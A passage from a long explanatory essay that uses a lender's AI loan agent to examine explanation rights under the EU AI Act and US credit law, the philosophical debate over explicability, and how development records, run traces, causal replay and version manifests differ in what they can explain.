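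The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act may not apply to any decisions yet. It covers only decisions that use a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the postponed sections include the rules on classifying systems as high-risk. If those rules don't yet apply, arguably no system counts as high-risk under Annex III. The counterargument is that Annex III already lists the systems, and that lawmakers who postponed other provisions by name could have postponed Article 86 as well.

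The exemption for older systems makes the right even harder to rely on today. Article 111(2) exempts operators of these systems from all of the Act except its prohibitions, and every system now in use predates the December 2027 cutoff. Read literally, the article also exempts deployers of these systems from Article 86.

Legal commentary on the omnibus has not resolved this. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that the provisions the omnibus did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the same date for general application. Neither mentions Article 86. The right probably has little or no practical effect before December 2027, but a court could decide otherwise. Until one does, an applicant would be wise to cite the GDPR first and Article 86 second.

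### What the logs can miss

Even when Article 12 applies, a lender could log everything its agent does and still not learn why an applicant was wrongly refused. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that the usual logs are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI systems work together on high-risk decisions. Such logs record inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors, but according to the paper, many serious failures come from confusion about who is doing what, poor delegation, or oversight that is only a formality.

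Suppose the loan officer approves 200 refusals in an hour without opening any of the bureau's records. The agent's trace for each application would look the same as if the officer had read every record with care. The paper proposes that logs also record:

- when authority passes between the person and the system
- what role the system was supposed to have and what role it had in practice
- the points at which a person was meant to check its work
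- attempts to notice and repair misunderstandings
- signs that the person and the system were working from the same information
- who owned the final decision

The paper illustrates the proposal with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case. An airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A log of the chat would record the wrong answer, but not whether anyone at the airline was responsible for checking what the chatbot told customers.

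These examples show what the extra records could contain, but not whether the records would catch more failures. The legal argument is also open to challenge. Article 12 explicitly requires logs to identify the people who verified the results for remote biometric identification, but not for credit or hiring, which suggests that lawmakers did not mean to require it there. However, the logs must help deployers monitor how a system operates, which is hard if they do not know whether anyone reads the refusals an agent drafts.

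### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or scored too low isn't enough.

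In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, stated that an algorithm's complexity does not excuse lenders from giving specific reasons. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, both of which remain in force. The changes to Regulation B that the Bureau proposed in November 2025 concerned discrimination, not these notices.

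For the loan, the notice could say "excessive obligations in relation to income", a phrase from the Bureau's sample form. The lender would not have to reveal the 40% limit or how far above it the applicant was. A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, would help more. Because the refusal relied on a credit report, the lender would have to name the credit bureau that supplied it and tell the applicant about the rights to get a free copy and dispute mistakes. The applicant could then find the repaid loan in the report and have the credit bureau investigate it, without learning how the agent worked.

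## Is explicability a moral principle or a means to other ends?

Philosophers disagree about whether a lender owes an explanation to applicants who can get mistakes corrected without one. Floridi and colleagues called explicability a principle, but they justified it by how it supports the four principles of bioethics. If explicability has no other value, anything that supported those four equally well could replace it.

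### Can a principle serve other principles?

Several critics think explicability doesn't belong on the list of principles at all. Adams (2023), in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, disagrees with them, but he reports an argument by João Cortese and colleagues that runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral principle is a general norm about something worth pursuing for its own sake.
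2. Explicability always matters for the sake of some other principle.
3. Explicability is therefore not a moral principle.

Cortese and colleagues still consider explanations important. They see explicability either as an epistemic requirement, meaning that it gives people knowledge they need to apply moral principles, or as a demand that follows from those principles. The lender, for example, needs to know which figures its agent relies on, and respect for applicants' autonomy arguably requires the lender to tell them. Frank Ursin and colleagues, whom Adams also discusses, applied the second idea to radiology. They argue that a fifth principle would add nothing, because the duty to avoid harm already requires doctors to explain their reasoning, autonomy requires an honest exchange of information with patients, and justice requires that patients can understand and appeal against what happens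 to them.

Adams rejects the first premise. The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who drew up the four principles, originally offered them as "mid-level" principles, which people with different moral theories could accept without agreeing on the reasons. Adams thinks explicability is also a mid-level principle because, he argues, any plausible moral theory would hold that professionals must understand their tools to be responsible for the harm they do with them. He also cites as a precedent the "mutuality principle" that Joseph DeMarco proposed for cases where the four principles conflict. It requires people to look for ways to avoid the conflict. Like explicability, it is about the other principles, but DeMarco maintains that it can't be derived from them.

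The critics can quote Beauchamp too, because he later described principles as the most general standards of conduct. But even if Adams is right that a principle can be a means, he does less to show that explicability demands anything the other four principles don't. His case for explicability rests on responsibility for harm, injustice and lost autonomy, which is close to what Ursin and colleagues say. He also claims that using a tool one knows one can't understand would be reckless, but doctors routinely do this with drugs.

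Explicability may be both a moral principle and a means to other ends. In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, published in *Organon F*, Cheon (2025) argues that explicability is a prima facie duty, which means that it holds unless something more important outweighs it, and that it also serves two further values, autonomy and trustworthiness. Similarly, surgeons have a duty to wash their hands, even though they do it only to prevent infection. Because washing is a means, the duty would lapse if another method kept their hands equally sterile.

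Cheon gives several examples of what could outweigh the duty. A more accurate diagnosis may matter more to a patient than an explained one, and an emergency may leave no time for explanations. A detailed account of why an employer rejected a job applicant might reveal private information. A simple model that everyone can follow may rely on facts that stand in for race or gender. Cheon says the legitimacy of each trade-off depends on whether the people affected accept it.

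### Does the duty belong to the decision or the machine?

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, accepts that some decisions need explaining but objects to a principle about AI. When his daughter hits her brother, he wants to know why. When she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why, he is content with a shrug, and he thinks it would be a mistake to require all children to be "explicable". His argument comes to this:

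1. A decision needs an explanation because of its context and the harm it could do.
2. Neither of these depends on what kind of process produced the decision.
3. The requirement therefore belongs to certain decisions, and a principle that AI must be explicable puts it in the wrong place.

Robbins adds that such a principle would rule out useful systems in settings where they do little harm. He describes software that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and on average 30 seconds faster. He argues that, at worst, the software misses a case that the operator would have missed anyway. He admits in a footnote that this isn't quite right, because operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the software reports one, and so miss cases they would once have caught.

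Most guidelines already limit the demand for explanations to decisions with serious consequences. Robbins replies that once the guidelines specify which decisions those are, the principle is no longer about AI. He seems to be right. American credit law, for example, requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a machine made the decision. But the kind of decision-maker can still affect how much harm a fault does. A loan officer who misreads out-of-date credit reports wrongs only the applicants that officer handles, while an AI agent with the same fault can wrong every applicant who has such a report.

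Robbins is no friend of unexplained loan refusals. He thinks they do require explanations, and concludes that lenders shouldn't use machine learning to make them. This is the "catch" in his title:

1. To judge whether a decision was justified, a person has to check whether the reasons for it were acceptable.
2. That person must already know which reasons are acceptable.
3. Anyone who knows this can program those reasons into ordinary software, whose rules people can read.
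4. So wherever a decision requires an explanation, there is no need for machine learning.

He imagines a system that refuses a loan because the applicant is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. Anyone can see that these reasons are unacceptable and that the ratio of debt to savings is a better one. In that case, he says, the lender could write a program that uses the ratio.

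The third step is the weak one, because recognising a bad reason takes far less knowledge than writing a complete formula. A loan officer can rule out height and still not know how to weigh income, debts, savings and years in a job together. Robbins allows that an explanation might reveal a reason nobody had thought of. If a medical system relied on a particular eye colour, doctors could test whether that colour is associated with the disease and then program it in. But a pattern among fifty interacting facts may be too complicated for anyone to turn into rules that a person could check.

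The argument works better against the part of the lender's agent that applies the 40% limit, because ordinary software could do that and a language model adds nothing. The model is useful for reading applications and records that arrive in many different forms, because nobody can write out all the rules for that in advance.

Robbins also thinks that the explanation should go to the person using the system, not the person it affects. He sees its purpose as "meaningful human control", the ability to accept, disregard, challenge or overrule the output. He argues that a loan applicant who learns that their debts were high relative to their income couldn't tell whether they were high enough to justify a refusal.

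Cheon answers that control is only one purpose of explicability. Applicants also need grounds for trusting the decision, and they should be given some information even if they may need more to judge it. The loan case supports Cheon because the applicant can spot the repaid loan when an experienced loan officer can't.

### Is accuracy enough?

If a system makes better decisions than people do, insisting on an explanation could do more harm than good. Cheon discusses the best-known advocate of this view, the philosopher Alex John London, who in 2019 criticised the idea that explanation should come before reliability in healthcare. The argument can be set out in four steps:

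1. Doctors often don't know why a treatment works, and their theories about it have often been wrong.
2. Careful tests can show that it works all the same.
3. If doctors choose a less accurate system because they can explain it, they will miss more diseases and order more unnecessary tests.
4. Doctors should therefore be free to use an unexplained system for any task at which tests have shown it to be better than the alternatives.

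Many cases in medical history support the first two steps. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the plausible theory that this would stop the disease from returning. Trials then showed that many women did equally well with much less drastic operations.

Adams describes a case in which good predictions could mislead doctors. A model learned from hospital data that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia, which was true only because hospitals had sent them to intensive care. A doctor who relied on the model to decide whom to admit would send home some of the patients who most needed treatment. Anyone who knows about lungs would notice this error, but Adams worries about similar ones that nobody would notice.

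A defender of accuracy can reply that the model had passed the wrong test. It predicted who would die after the usual care, while the doctor needed to know who would die without it. The remedy is to test systems on the exact task they will perform. This is a good reply, but someone first has to notice that the test is wrong, and examining what the model relies on is one way to do that.

Cheon grants that people can reasonably take a pill without an explanation of how it works if trials have proved it safe and effective and they know when to take it. Cheon thinks decisions about people are different because trust involves more than relying on something to work. Drawing on the philosopher Karen Jones, Cheon says that trustworthy people are competent and responsive, meaning that they treat someone's counting on them as a reason to act accordingly. The people and institutions around a machine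 can be responsive in this sense, even though the machine can't. Applicants count on them for a fair decision, and Cheon argues that nobody can make sure a decision was fair without knowing its basis.

This last claim is too strong. Researchers can detect some kinds of unfairness by comparing results across groups, without an explanation. Robbins mentions a system for recognising cancerous moles that outperformed dermatologists overall but did poorly on dark skin. Skin colour wasn't one of its reasons for calling a mole malignant, so a list of its reasons would not have exposed the problem.

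Accuracy is a worse substitute in lending, for two other reasons. A doctor can usually check a diagnosis later, for example with a biopsy, but a lender doesn't normally learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could find out only by lending to some of them anyway. An accuracy rate also describes a whole group of decisions. If an agent is right about 99% of 10,000 applications, it is wrong about 100, and the accuracy rate doesn't show which.

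### Do people explain themselves any better?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics of opaque AI have an exaggerated idea of how well people can explain their own decisions. Their argument is roughly this:

1. People who decide on loans or bail rely heavily on hunches, and they are often mistaken about their own reasons.
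2. Others nevertheless accept the ordinary reasons they give, without asking what went on in their brains.
3. Machines should meet the same standard as people.
4. It is therefore enough for a machine's decisions to come with reasons of the ordinary kind, and nobody should demand an account of its inner workings.

One researcher is quoted as saying that human credit checkers form much of their opinion in the first few seconds, and that a well-dressed applicant has a better chance than a scruffy one. A loan officer influenced by an applicant's clothes will probably cite the applicant's income as the reason for the decision, and may sincerely believe it.

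Ordinary reasons here are explanations in terms of what someone believed and wanted. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behavior the "intentional stance". For the lender's agent, such an explanation might be that it took the debt payments to be 45% of income and was trying to follow a policy with a limit of 40%. The values of the agent's parameters would not help the applicant, just as a scan of the loan officer's brain would not.

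This argument is about what an explanation should contain. Zerilli and colleagues favour a legal right to an explanation, and even say that transparency can be valuable in itself, as a "right to know". Others could use the same comparison against the principle as a whole. Adams considers the objection that if explicability is a principle, doctors violate it every day, because they often can't explain their judgements. He replies that others can often find the reasons in a doctor's training and the norms of the profession, even when the doctor can't state them. He argues that nothing comparable lies reliably behind an AI system's output.

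Adams's reply works for typical decisions. The norms of banking explain why loan officers look at debt, but not why this officer refused this applicant, let alone how the shirt affected the decision. A more practical difference is that people can answer questions. *Ethical considerations about artificial intelligence for prognostication in intensive care* (2019) grants that human thinking is opaque, but says that colleagues can ask a doctor to justify a conclusion they doubt, and that no AI design yet supported such a relationship. Language models now also give reasons on request, so the harder question for both people and machines is whether the reasons they give are the real ones.

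Part of the double standard may come from overconfidence. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people demand more transparency from algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. If so, overconfidence would explain the double standard but not justify it. Günther and Kasirzadeh try to justify it in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, where they identify two kinds of situation in which they think algorithms should be more transparent than people.

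Equal treatment would not necessarily mean a looser standard for machines, though. A lender could accept vague reasons from its agent, but it could instead require its loan officers to record which documents they read and which figures they used.

### Planning ahead and complaining afterwards

The most developed case for a right to explanation applies to people and machines alike. Vredenburgh, in *The right to explanation*, begins with the hero of Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and eventually execute without ever telling him the charge. He can't defend himself, and he couldn't have avoided punishment by obeying the rules, because he doesn't know what they are. Her argument has four premises:

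1. People have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy": having a say in the rules, planning their lives around them, and challenging mistakes and unfairness.
2. Powerful institutions that people can't realistically avoid are fair and legitimate only if people can do these things.
3. People can't do them without explanations.
4. Institutions can provide the necessary explanations at a tolerable cost.

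She concludes that people have a right to explanations from such institutions.

An obvious objection to the third premise is that regulators could check for unfairness without explaining anything to individuals. Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was turned down for all of them after personality tests. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination because Behm had bipolar disorder, and filed a complaint. Most people in Behm's position don't have a parent who is a lawyer. Even if they learn their score, they don't know what it was meant to measure or whether it was a sensible measure, so they can't tell that they have grounds for complaint.

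Vredenburgh limits what institutions have to explain, to reduce the burden on them. They should give the relevant rules in general terms and the reasons for them, and tell people what tends to lead to a better outcome. They needn't describe every step of an individual decision, but they should provide free experts to help people use the information. She illustrates this with an Australian system that accused welfare recipients of having been overpaid. The system spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, although many of them had seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could recognise the mistake in their own cases without seeing the detailed calculation.

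Likewise, the loan applicant could tell from the 40% limit alone that something had gone wrong, but not what.

General rules help less with the network that turns fifty facts into a score, because any rule short enough to be useful only approximates how the network works. A person who follows an inaccurate rule might pay off the wrong debt and be refused again. Vredenburgh accepts that some systems are like this. When the stakes are high and a decision harms people or withholds something they are entitled to, she thinks the right to explanation rules out opaque procedures that leave them no way to learn how to meet the requirements. She is willing to accept rougher explanations when the decision gives people a benefit.

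In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, no such right exists. They consider several versions, including a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision and a right to a higher-level explanation, which is closer to what Vredenburgh proposes. According to a notice by the research group MINT, with which both are affiliated, they accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes but consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Vredenburgh also says that requiring explanations can sometimes be too burdensome. If people depend on a single score to get credit, for example, it may be better to give them other ways to qualify than to explain the score in greater detail.

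### When a reliable system allows appeals

Suppose the lender switches to the network with fifty inputs and tests it properly, even lending to a random sample of the people the network would have refused. The network makes fewer mistakes than the loan officers in every group the lender checks. Anyone it refuses can ask a person to review the file.

If explicability is only a means, the lender might owe these applicants no explanation, because the tests would have dealt with harm and with unfairness between groups, and the appeal would deal with individual mistakes. But if it is a prima facie duty of the kind Cheon describes, the lender would still have to show that it had good reasons for using a system it can't explain, and that the people affected accept the trade-off.

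Explanations may also matter for a reason other than improving decisions. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them, and that opaque systems could make this impossible. A low error rate wouldn't resolve that concern. The concern applies most clearly to the state, for instance when an office cuts someone's benefits, and less clearly to one private lender among many.

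In practice, the appeal is hard to separate from the explanation. Vredenburgh points out that an appeals process is useless to people who don't know whether they should appeal. The lender could review every refusal without waiting for an appeal, but the reviewer would have no reason to doubt the bureau's figure. So even a lender that regards explicability purely as a means should tell applicants which debts it counted. If explicability is a principle, the lender also owes them an account of how the network weighed those debts. If it can't give one, it owes them its reasons for using a network it can't explain and the name of someone who answers for that choice.

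## How does tracing how a system was built differ from explaining how it reasons?

A lender that agrees to explain its refusals still has to decide what to explain. An applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" may want to know how the lender set up its agent or what the agent did with this one application. In both cases, the applicant may be asking for the facts or for the reasons behind them. That makes four questions:

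| | What happened? | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| Making the system | Which language model, instructions and policy version did the lender have in place? | Why did the lender set the limit at 40%? |
| One run | Which bureau record did the agent read, and when? | Why did the agent refuse the application? |

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction between records "about" a system, which cover how people commissioned, built and monitored it, and records "from" the system, which describe what it did in use. *What goes into an explanation?* by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, similarly separates process-based explanations, which show that an organisation designed and used its system responsibly, from outcome-based explanations, which give the reasoning behind a particular decision. Wang and colleagues divide the bottom row of the table,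 separating what happened in a run from what influenced the outcome and what evidence supports it.

### Why one answer doesn't supply the others

The development record might show that a certain engineer entered the 40% limit on 3 March, but not why. The reason may be that borrowers above 40% had missed far more payments on the lender's earlier loans. A memo could give that reason, but it wouldn't prove that the agent was using the 40% limit on the day of the refusal.

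Accurate records can also show that a decision about the system had no good basis. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, distinguishes traceability (how recorded items relate to each other) from justifiability (whether the evidence available at the time was good enough to support releasing a system). Suppose the lender tested its agent on old applications and then switched to a newer language model before launch. Accurate records of both events would show that nobody had tested the system now in use.

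Many lenders couldn't be sure which version they had tested. Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms for releasing software and AI systems, and none recorded by default an identifier computed from the content of the model version, instructions, tools and settings together. Of the 27 platforms for models and agents, 16 instead used version numbers with labels that someone can later move to a different version.

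Even a perfect development record wouldn't explain why the agent refused a particular application. Suppose the lender runs the same application through the same agent twice. In one run, the agent calculates that debts are 45% of income and refuses because that is over the limit. In the other, it reads the attached job contract, which ends in three months, and refuses because the income is uncertain. The model, instructions and policy are identical in both runs, so nothing in the development record distinguishes the two refusals.

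Even a complete record, with the model's parameters, the inputs and the random draws, would not give a reason for the refusal that anyone could follow. Anyone could in principle use it to recompute the run exactly, but that would only produce the same refusal again.

A trace would probably distinguish these two runs, but in other cases it can leave the reason unclear. Suppose the bureau's record also lists a phone bill that the applicant paid late. The agent read the whole record before refusing, so the trace contains both the late payment and the debts of 1,350, but it doesn't show whether the late payment affected the refusal. Wang and colleagues therefore don't treat the order of two steps as evidence that the later one depended on the earlier one. They note that a log can show that one agent sent another a message, but never that the outcome would have been different without it.

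A transcript of an agent's run can't separate a cause of failure from something that merely happened in the same run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, think that much research on agents' failures overlooks this. Researchers commonly give finished transcripts to a person or a language model to identify what went wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to test claims about causes by continuing the run from the same point with only the suspected cause changed. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) presents software for a similar test, which redoes one step of a run and measures how the probabilities of the possible outcomes shift.

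For the late payment, the lender would want to know the difference

P(refusal | late payment in the record) − P(refusal | no late payment in the record).

If the agent refused 97 times out of 100 with the late payment and 96 times without it, the late payment hardly mattered. If the agent refused only 10 times without it, the late payment mattered a great deal, even if the refusal letter mentioned only debt.

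This test works only if each repeat starts from the same situation, which is easy to get wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp paused a test task at 24 points, saved the software's state and continued from copies of it. They used a fixed script in place of a language model and made tools fail at random. The copies agreed with each other at all 24 points, but they differed from the original run at 9 points when the failure rate was 5% and at 20 points when it was 20%. The saved state had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The task's final result was the same throughout, so comparing only the results would not have revealed the problem. The experiment doesn't show how often such gaps would change what a real agent does.

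A change that fixes the outcome may not show where the problem started. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which scores diagnoses of failed runs by whether acting on them helps, notes this limit of its own scores. For instance, the agent would have avoided the wrong refusal by asking the applicant for recent bank statements, but the problem started with the bureau's out-of-date record.

The word "why" also covers what caused a decision and what justified it. The bureau's figure caused the refusal but didn't justify refusing someone whose real debts were below the limit. An agent could also refuse someone because of a late phone bill and then cite the 40% rule, which might justify the refusal under the lender's policy but didn't cause it.

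Suppose the lender does establish the cause and correctly tells the applicant that debts of 45% were over the limit. The applicant still wouldn't know who chose the limit, or who decided that the agent could use the bureau's figures without checking how old they were. An explanation of the model alone will miss problems that begin elsewhere. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) note that problems with automated decisions often begin outside the model, for example in mistaken design assumptions or in the purpose an organisation uses it for.

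Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, worry that explanations could hide who is responsible. If a system seems to give reasons for its own decisions, people may blame it instead of its developers. They may also blame the applicant, because they mistakenly believe that anyone who receives an explanation has control over the result. The paper cites studies in which people blamed AI systems for harm about as much as they blamed humans, but those studies concern AI systems in general and don't show that explanations add to the blame.

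The ICO's guidance treats responsibility as a separate type of explanation, which covers who was involved at each stage and whom to contact for a human review. A lender could include both types in the same letter but would have to get the information for each from different places.

### One word for different records

Depending on the document, "traceability" refers to records of how people made a system or records of what the system did. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) defines it as documenting every stage of the data lifecycle, from collection to updating or retiring the system. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), it concerns whether people can reconstruct and understand a system's decisions. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for linking a language model's output to its training data.

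Other definitions are broader. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct which configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time, and to link outcomes to design choices and responsible parties. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) also includes the system's purpose and requires records that explain why the system behaves as it does, so a system must be explainable to count as traceable.

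These differences can cause misunderstandings. If a lender asks a supplier whether its agent is "traceable", the supplier could honestly say yes because it documented its training data thoroughly, even if it deletes all of the agent's reasoning traces after a day. The lender might not find out until an applicant complains.

Definitions of traceability also change what the European expert group's guidelines require when a developer can't explain an output, since traceability is one of the measures the guidelines suggest instead. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) calls a system traceable only if an outside auditor can follow the whole causal chain from input to output. No system that relies on a black box meets this definition, so the guidelines would be suggesting a measure that developers of these systems can't take.

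The expert group evidently meant something less demanding. PANELFIT's *Ethical and legal issues* describes the requirement as one for developers to document the data, the processes and algorithms behind a decision, and the decisions themselves. It adds that this "enables identification of the reasons why an AI-decision was erroneous". Developers can find the reason this way if a wrong figure caused the error, but not if a network gave fifty correct figures the wrong weights.

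### Can records stand in for an explanation?

*Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) concludes from the guidelines that traceability can be a minimum requirement when full explainability isn't possible. Whether that minimum is enough depends on what someone needs it for. Suppose the lender using the fifty-input network keeps every fact the network used, with its source and date, along with the model version, the score and the pass mark.

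These records are enough to correct the data. An applicant who sees a repaid loan among the fifty facts can have it removed without knowing how much weight the network gave it. The lender can then rerun the network with the corrected data and see whether the result changes.

The records would also help to find many faults and the people responsible for them. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) propose recording how data flows through all the systems and organisations that contribute to a decision. Such records could show whether a bad outcome began with a faulty sensor, a designer's poor choice of data or a model used for the wrong task. In the loan example, the lender could trace the wrong figure to the bureau, and perhaps to the bank that never reported the final repayment. Singh and colleagues point out that the same records can clear people who acted correctly. The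 records wouldn't always settle who was at fault, though, because that also depends on whose job it was to check the figure.

Records are much less useful to someone who wants to contest the reason for a decision. Suppose all fifty facts are correct, and the network marks an applicant down for moving house three times in two years. The applicant moved to follow work and would consider this unfair, but the records list the moves as one of the fifty facts without showing that they counted against the applicant. Vredenburgh, the ICO and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) all hold that people need to know the reasons for a decision to challenge it or get a different one next time. In guidance quoted in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), European data protection authorities apply this to lenders, which must be able to explain any credit score they rely on.

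Records don't reliably predict the next decision either. Singh and colleagues observe that a system's past behaviour can indicate how it will behave in future but doesn't guarantee it. If an applicant asked whether paying off 200 a month of debt would be enough to get the loan, the lender could give a reasonable estimate by looking up similar applicants among thousands of old decisions. The estimate would be worse for unusual applicants, and could be useless once the lender replaced the network.

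A defender of records can reply that a false explanation is worse than none, since it could lead an applicant to pay off the wrong debt. Wang and colleagues consider links that software logs automatically more reliable than those someone infers afterwards, and any reason the lender gave for the network's score would be an inference. Cobbe and colleagues also object that explaining models to the public leaves individuals to understand and challenge systems they often can't avoid. They would rather organisations kept records of the whole process, from commissioning a system to the effects of its decisions, so that regulators and others can review it. They base this on English administrative law, under which courts review how public bodies reach decisions.

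Records can also supply much of an explanation. Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, worked with a credit rating agency on explanations for refused credit card applications. Their system uses a software application's logs to record which data, people and organisations contributed to a decision, then selects the relevant facts and turns them into sentences. They chose a conventional text generator because generative AI can produce false statements. Development took as little as two hours per sentence. However, they measured the resources needed to produce explanations, not whether applicants understood them, and the provenance they recorded covers what happens around a black box but not inside it.

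Those who insist on explanations can answer that records mislead people too. Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records can make a problem seem to be in the wrong place, which could happen if the lender logged only the 45% ratio. Even complete records wouldn't help the applicant who moved house three times, because they contain nothing false to correct.

The lender could run the network again with one house move instead of three. If the refusal became an approval, the lender would have a reason to give the applicant, but that reason would be an explanation built from the records. If such tests didn't reveal a reason, keeping more records of the same kind wouldn't help. The lender would have to use a simpler system or give the decision to a loan officer who can answer the applicant's questions.

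## How is the making of a system traced?

Several organisations helped make the lender's agent. A supplier collected text and trained the language model, the credit bureau built the tool that returns people's debts, and the lender's engineers wrote the instructions and ran a trial. To find out why the agent accepts old bureau records, the lender needs documents from all of them. It also has to know which documents describe the version that made the decision.

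### From data to a finished model

The record starts with the data. For each dataset, a developer can note where it came from, when, and under what licence. Hohensinner and colleagues call this information "provenance" and use "lineage" for how the data changed afterwards, though many people use the two words interchangeably. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a well-known format for documenting datasets, the datasheet. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to disclose what a dataset contains, how it was collected, its purpose and its terms of use.

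Developers usually remove duplicates and poor-quality pages from their data before using it, and people or other models add labels. Suppose the lender's engineers built their trial from old applications and dropped any that left the "employer" field blank. That would remove most self-employed applicants, so the trial's good results wouldn't apply to them. An auditor could spot this quickly in a filtering log, but might never notice it in the finished dataset.

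When nobody kept a log, researchers can try to reconstruct one. Hohensinner and colleagues describe a system called DATALORE, in which a language model suggests changes that could have turned one table into another. The system accepts a suggestion if it produces the second table. But different changes can produce the same table, so the reconstruction is a possible history and may not be the actual one.

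To make training traceable, developers can record the configuration (the type of network, the settings, the software versions and the order of the data) and save checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters at different points in training. If the finished model behaves strangely, they can test earlier checkpoints to find out roughly when the problem appeared.

Evaluation reports record which tests the developer ran, on which version, and with what results. A model card, a format proposed by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, summarises a model's performance, limitations and ethical issues for people who might use it. A system card does the same for a whole product, including the filters and instructions around the model.

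An AI bill of materials lists a system's components, such as its base model, datasets and licences, in a form that software can read. If a dataset turned out to contain stolen bank records, a company could search its bills of materials for every model that used the dataset, which would be hard to do with a thousand model cards.

Signing is meant to prove that a particular file is the model these documents describe, which none of the documents does. *Sentry* (2025) explains the usual method. Software computes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters it, and the developer signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file is the one the developer signed. A common specification from the Open Source Security Foundation covers the hashes of all the files in a model's folder.

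The signature doesn't show whether the model is any good or whether its documents are true. It also stops applying when someone changes the file. Many users run "quantized" models, which store the parameters less precisely to save memory. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) takes its title from the difference between the model a developer signed and the smaller one a user runs.

### What changes after training

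A supplier can document a model perfectly and still know little about an agent that uses it. The lender can change the agent's behaviour without changing the model's parameters, for example by rewriting the agent's instructions. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or faulty updates changed the instructions of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

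Other parts of an agent are easier to overlook. The model chooses and uses its tools partly on the basis of short written descriptions. If an engineer shortened "returns debts as last reported, which may be months ago" to "returns debts", the agent would have less reason to question an old figure. The documents the agent retrieves can also change when the lender updates its policy. Some agents also have a memory of notes from earlier runs. If an agent had noted that an employer offers only short contracts, it might treat the next applicant from that employer differently, even though no engineer had changed anything.

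The supplier may also change the model without telling the companies that use it. These companies send requests over the internet to a fixed address, called an endpoint, which can stay the same when the model behind it changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes how researchers monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They asked each one for a single word fragment and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggested that something had changed. The researchers concluded that undisclosed changes were widespread, even for models whose parameters are public. They had no independent record to check this against. Two providers replied that they couldn't share details, though one of them added that it makes changes regularly.

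*Silent Updates* (2026) points out what this does to documentation: the model in the compliance file may not be the one that customers are using. A version manifest is one way to keep track of all these changes. It is a single file that lists the exact version of every part of the agent, and the lender would make a new one whenever any part changed. For the loan agent, it might look like this:

| Part | Entry in the manifest |
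|---|---|
| Language model | Supplier, exact dated version (never "latest"), settings, link to the model card and bill of materials |
| Instructions | Version 14, full text, author, approver |
| Tools | Credit bureau query, version 3, with the description that the model sees |
| Retrieval sources | Lending policy of 3 March, with the 40% limit and the memo that gives the reason for it |
| Memory | Off; the agent keeps nothing from one application to the next |
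| Harness | Version of the code that runs the loop and limits the number of steps |
| Tests | Date and results of the trial on old applications, and the manifest the agent had at the time |
| Release | Who approved this version, and when |
| Fingerprint | A hash of everything above except the tests and release, which the log of each run repeats |

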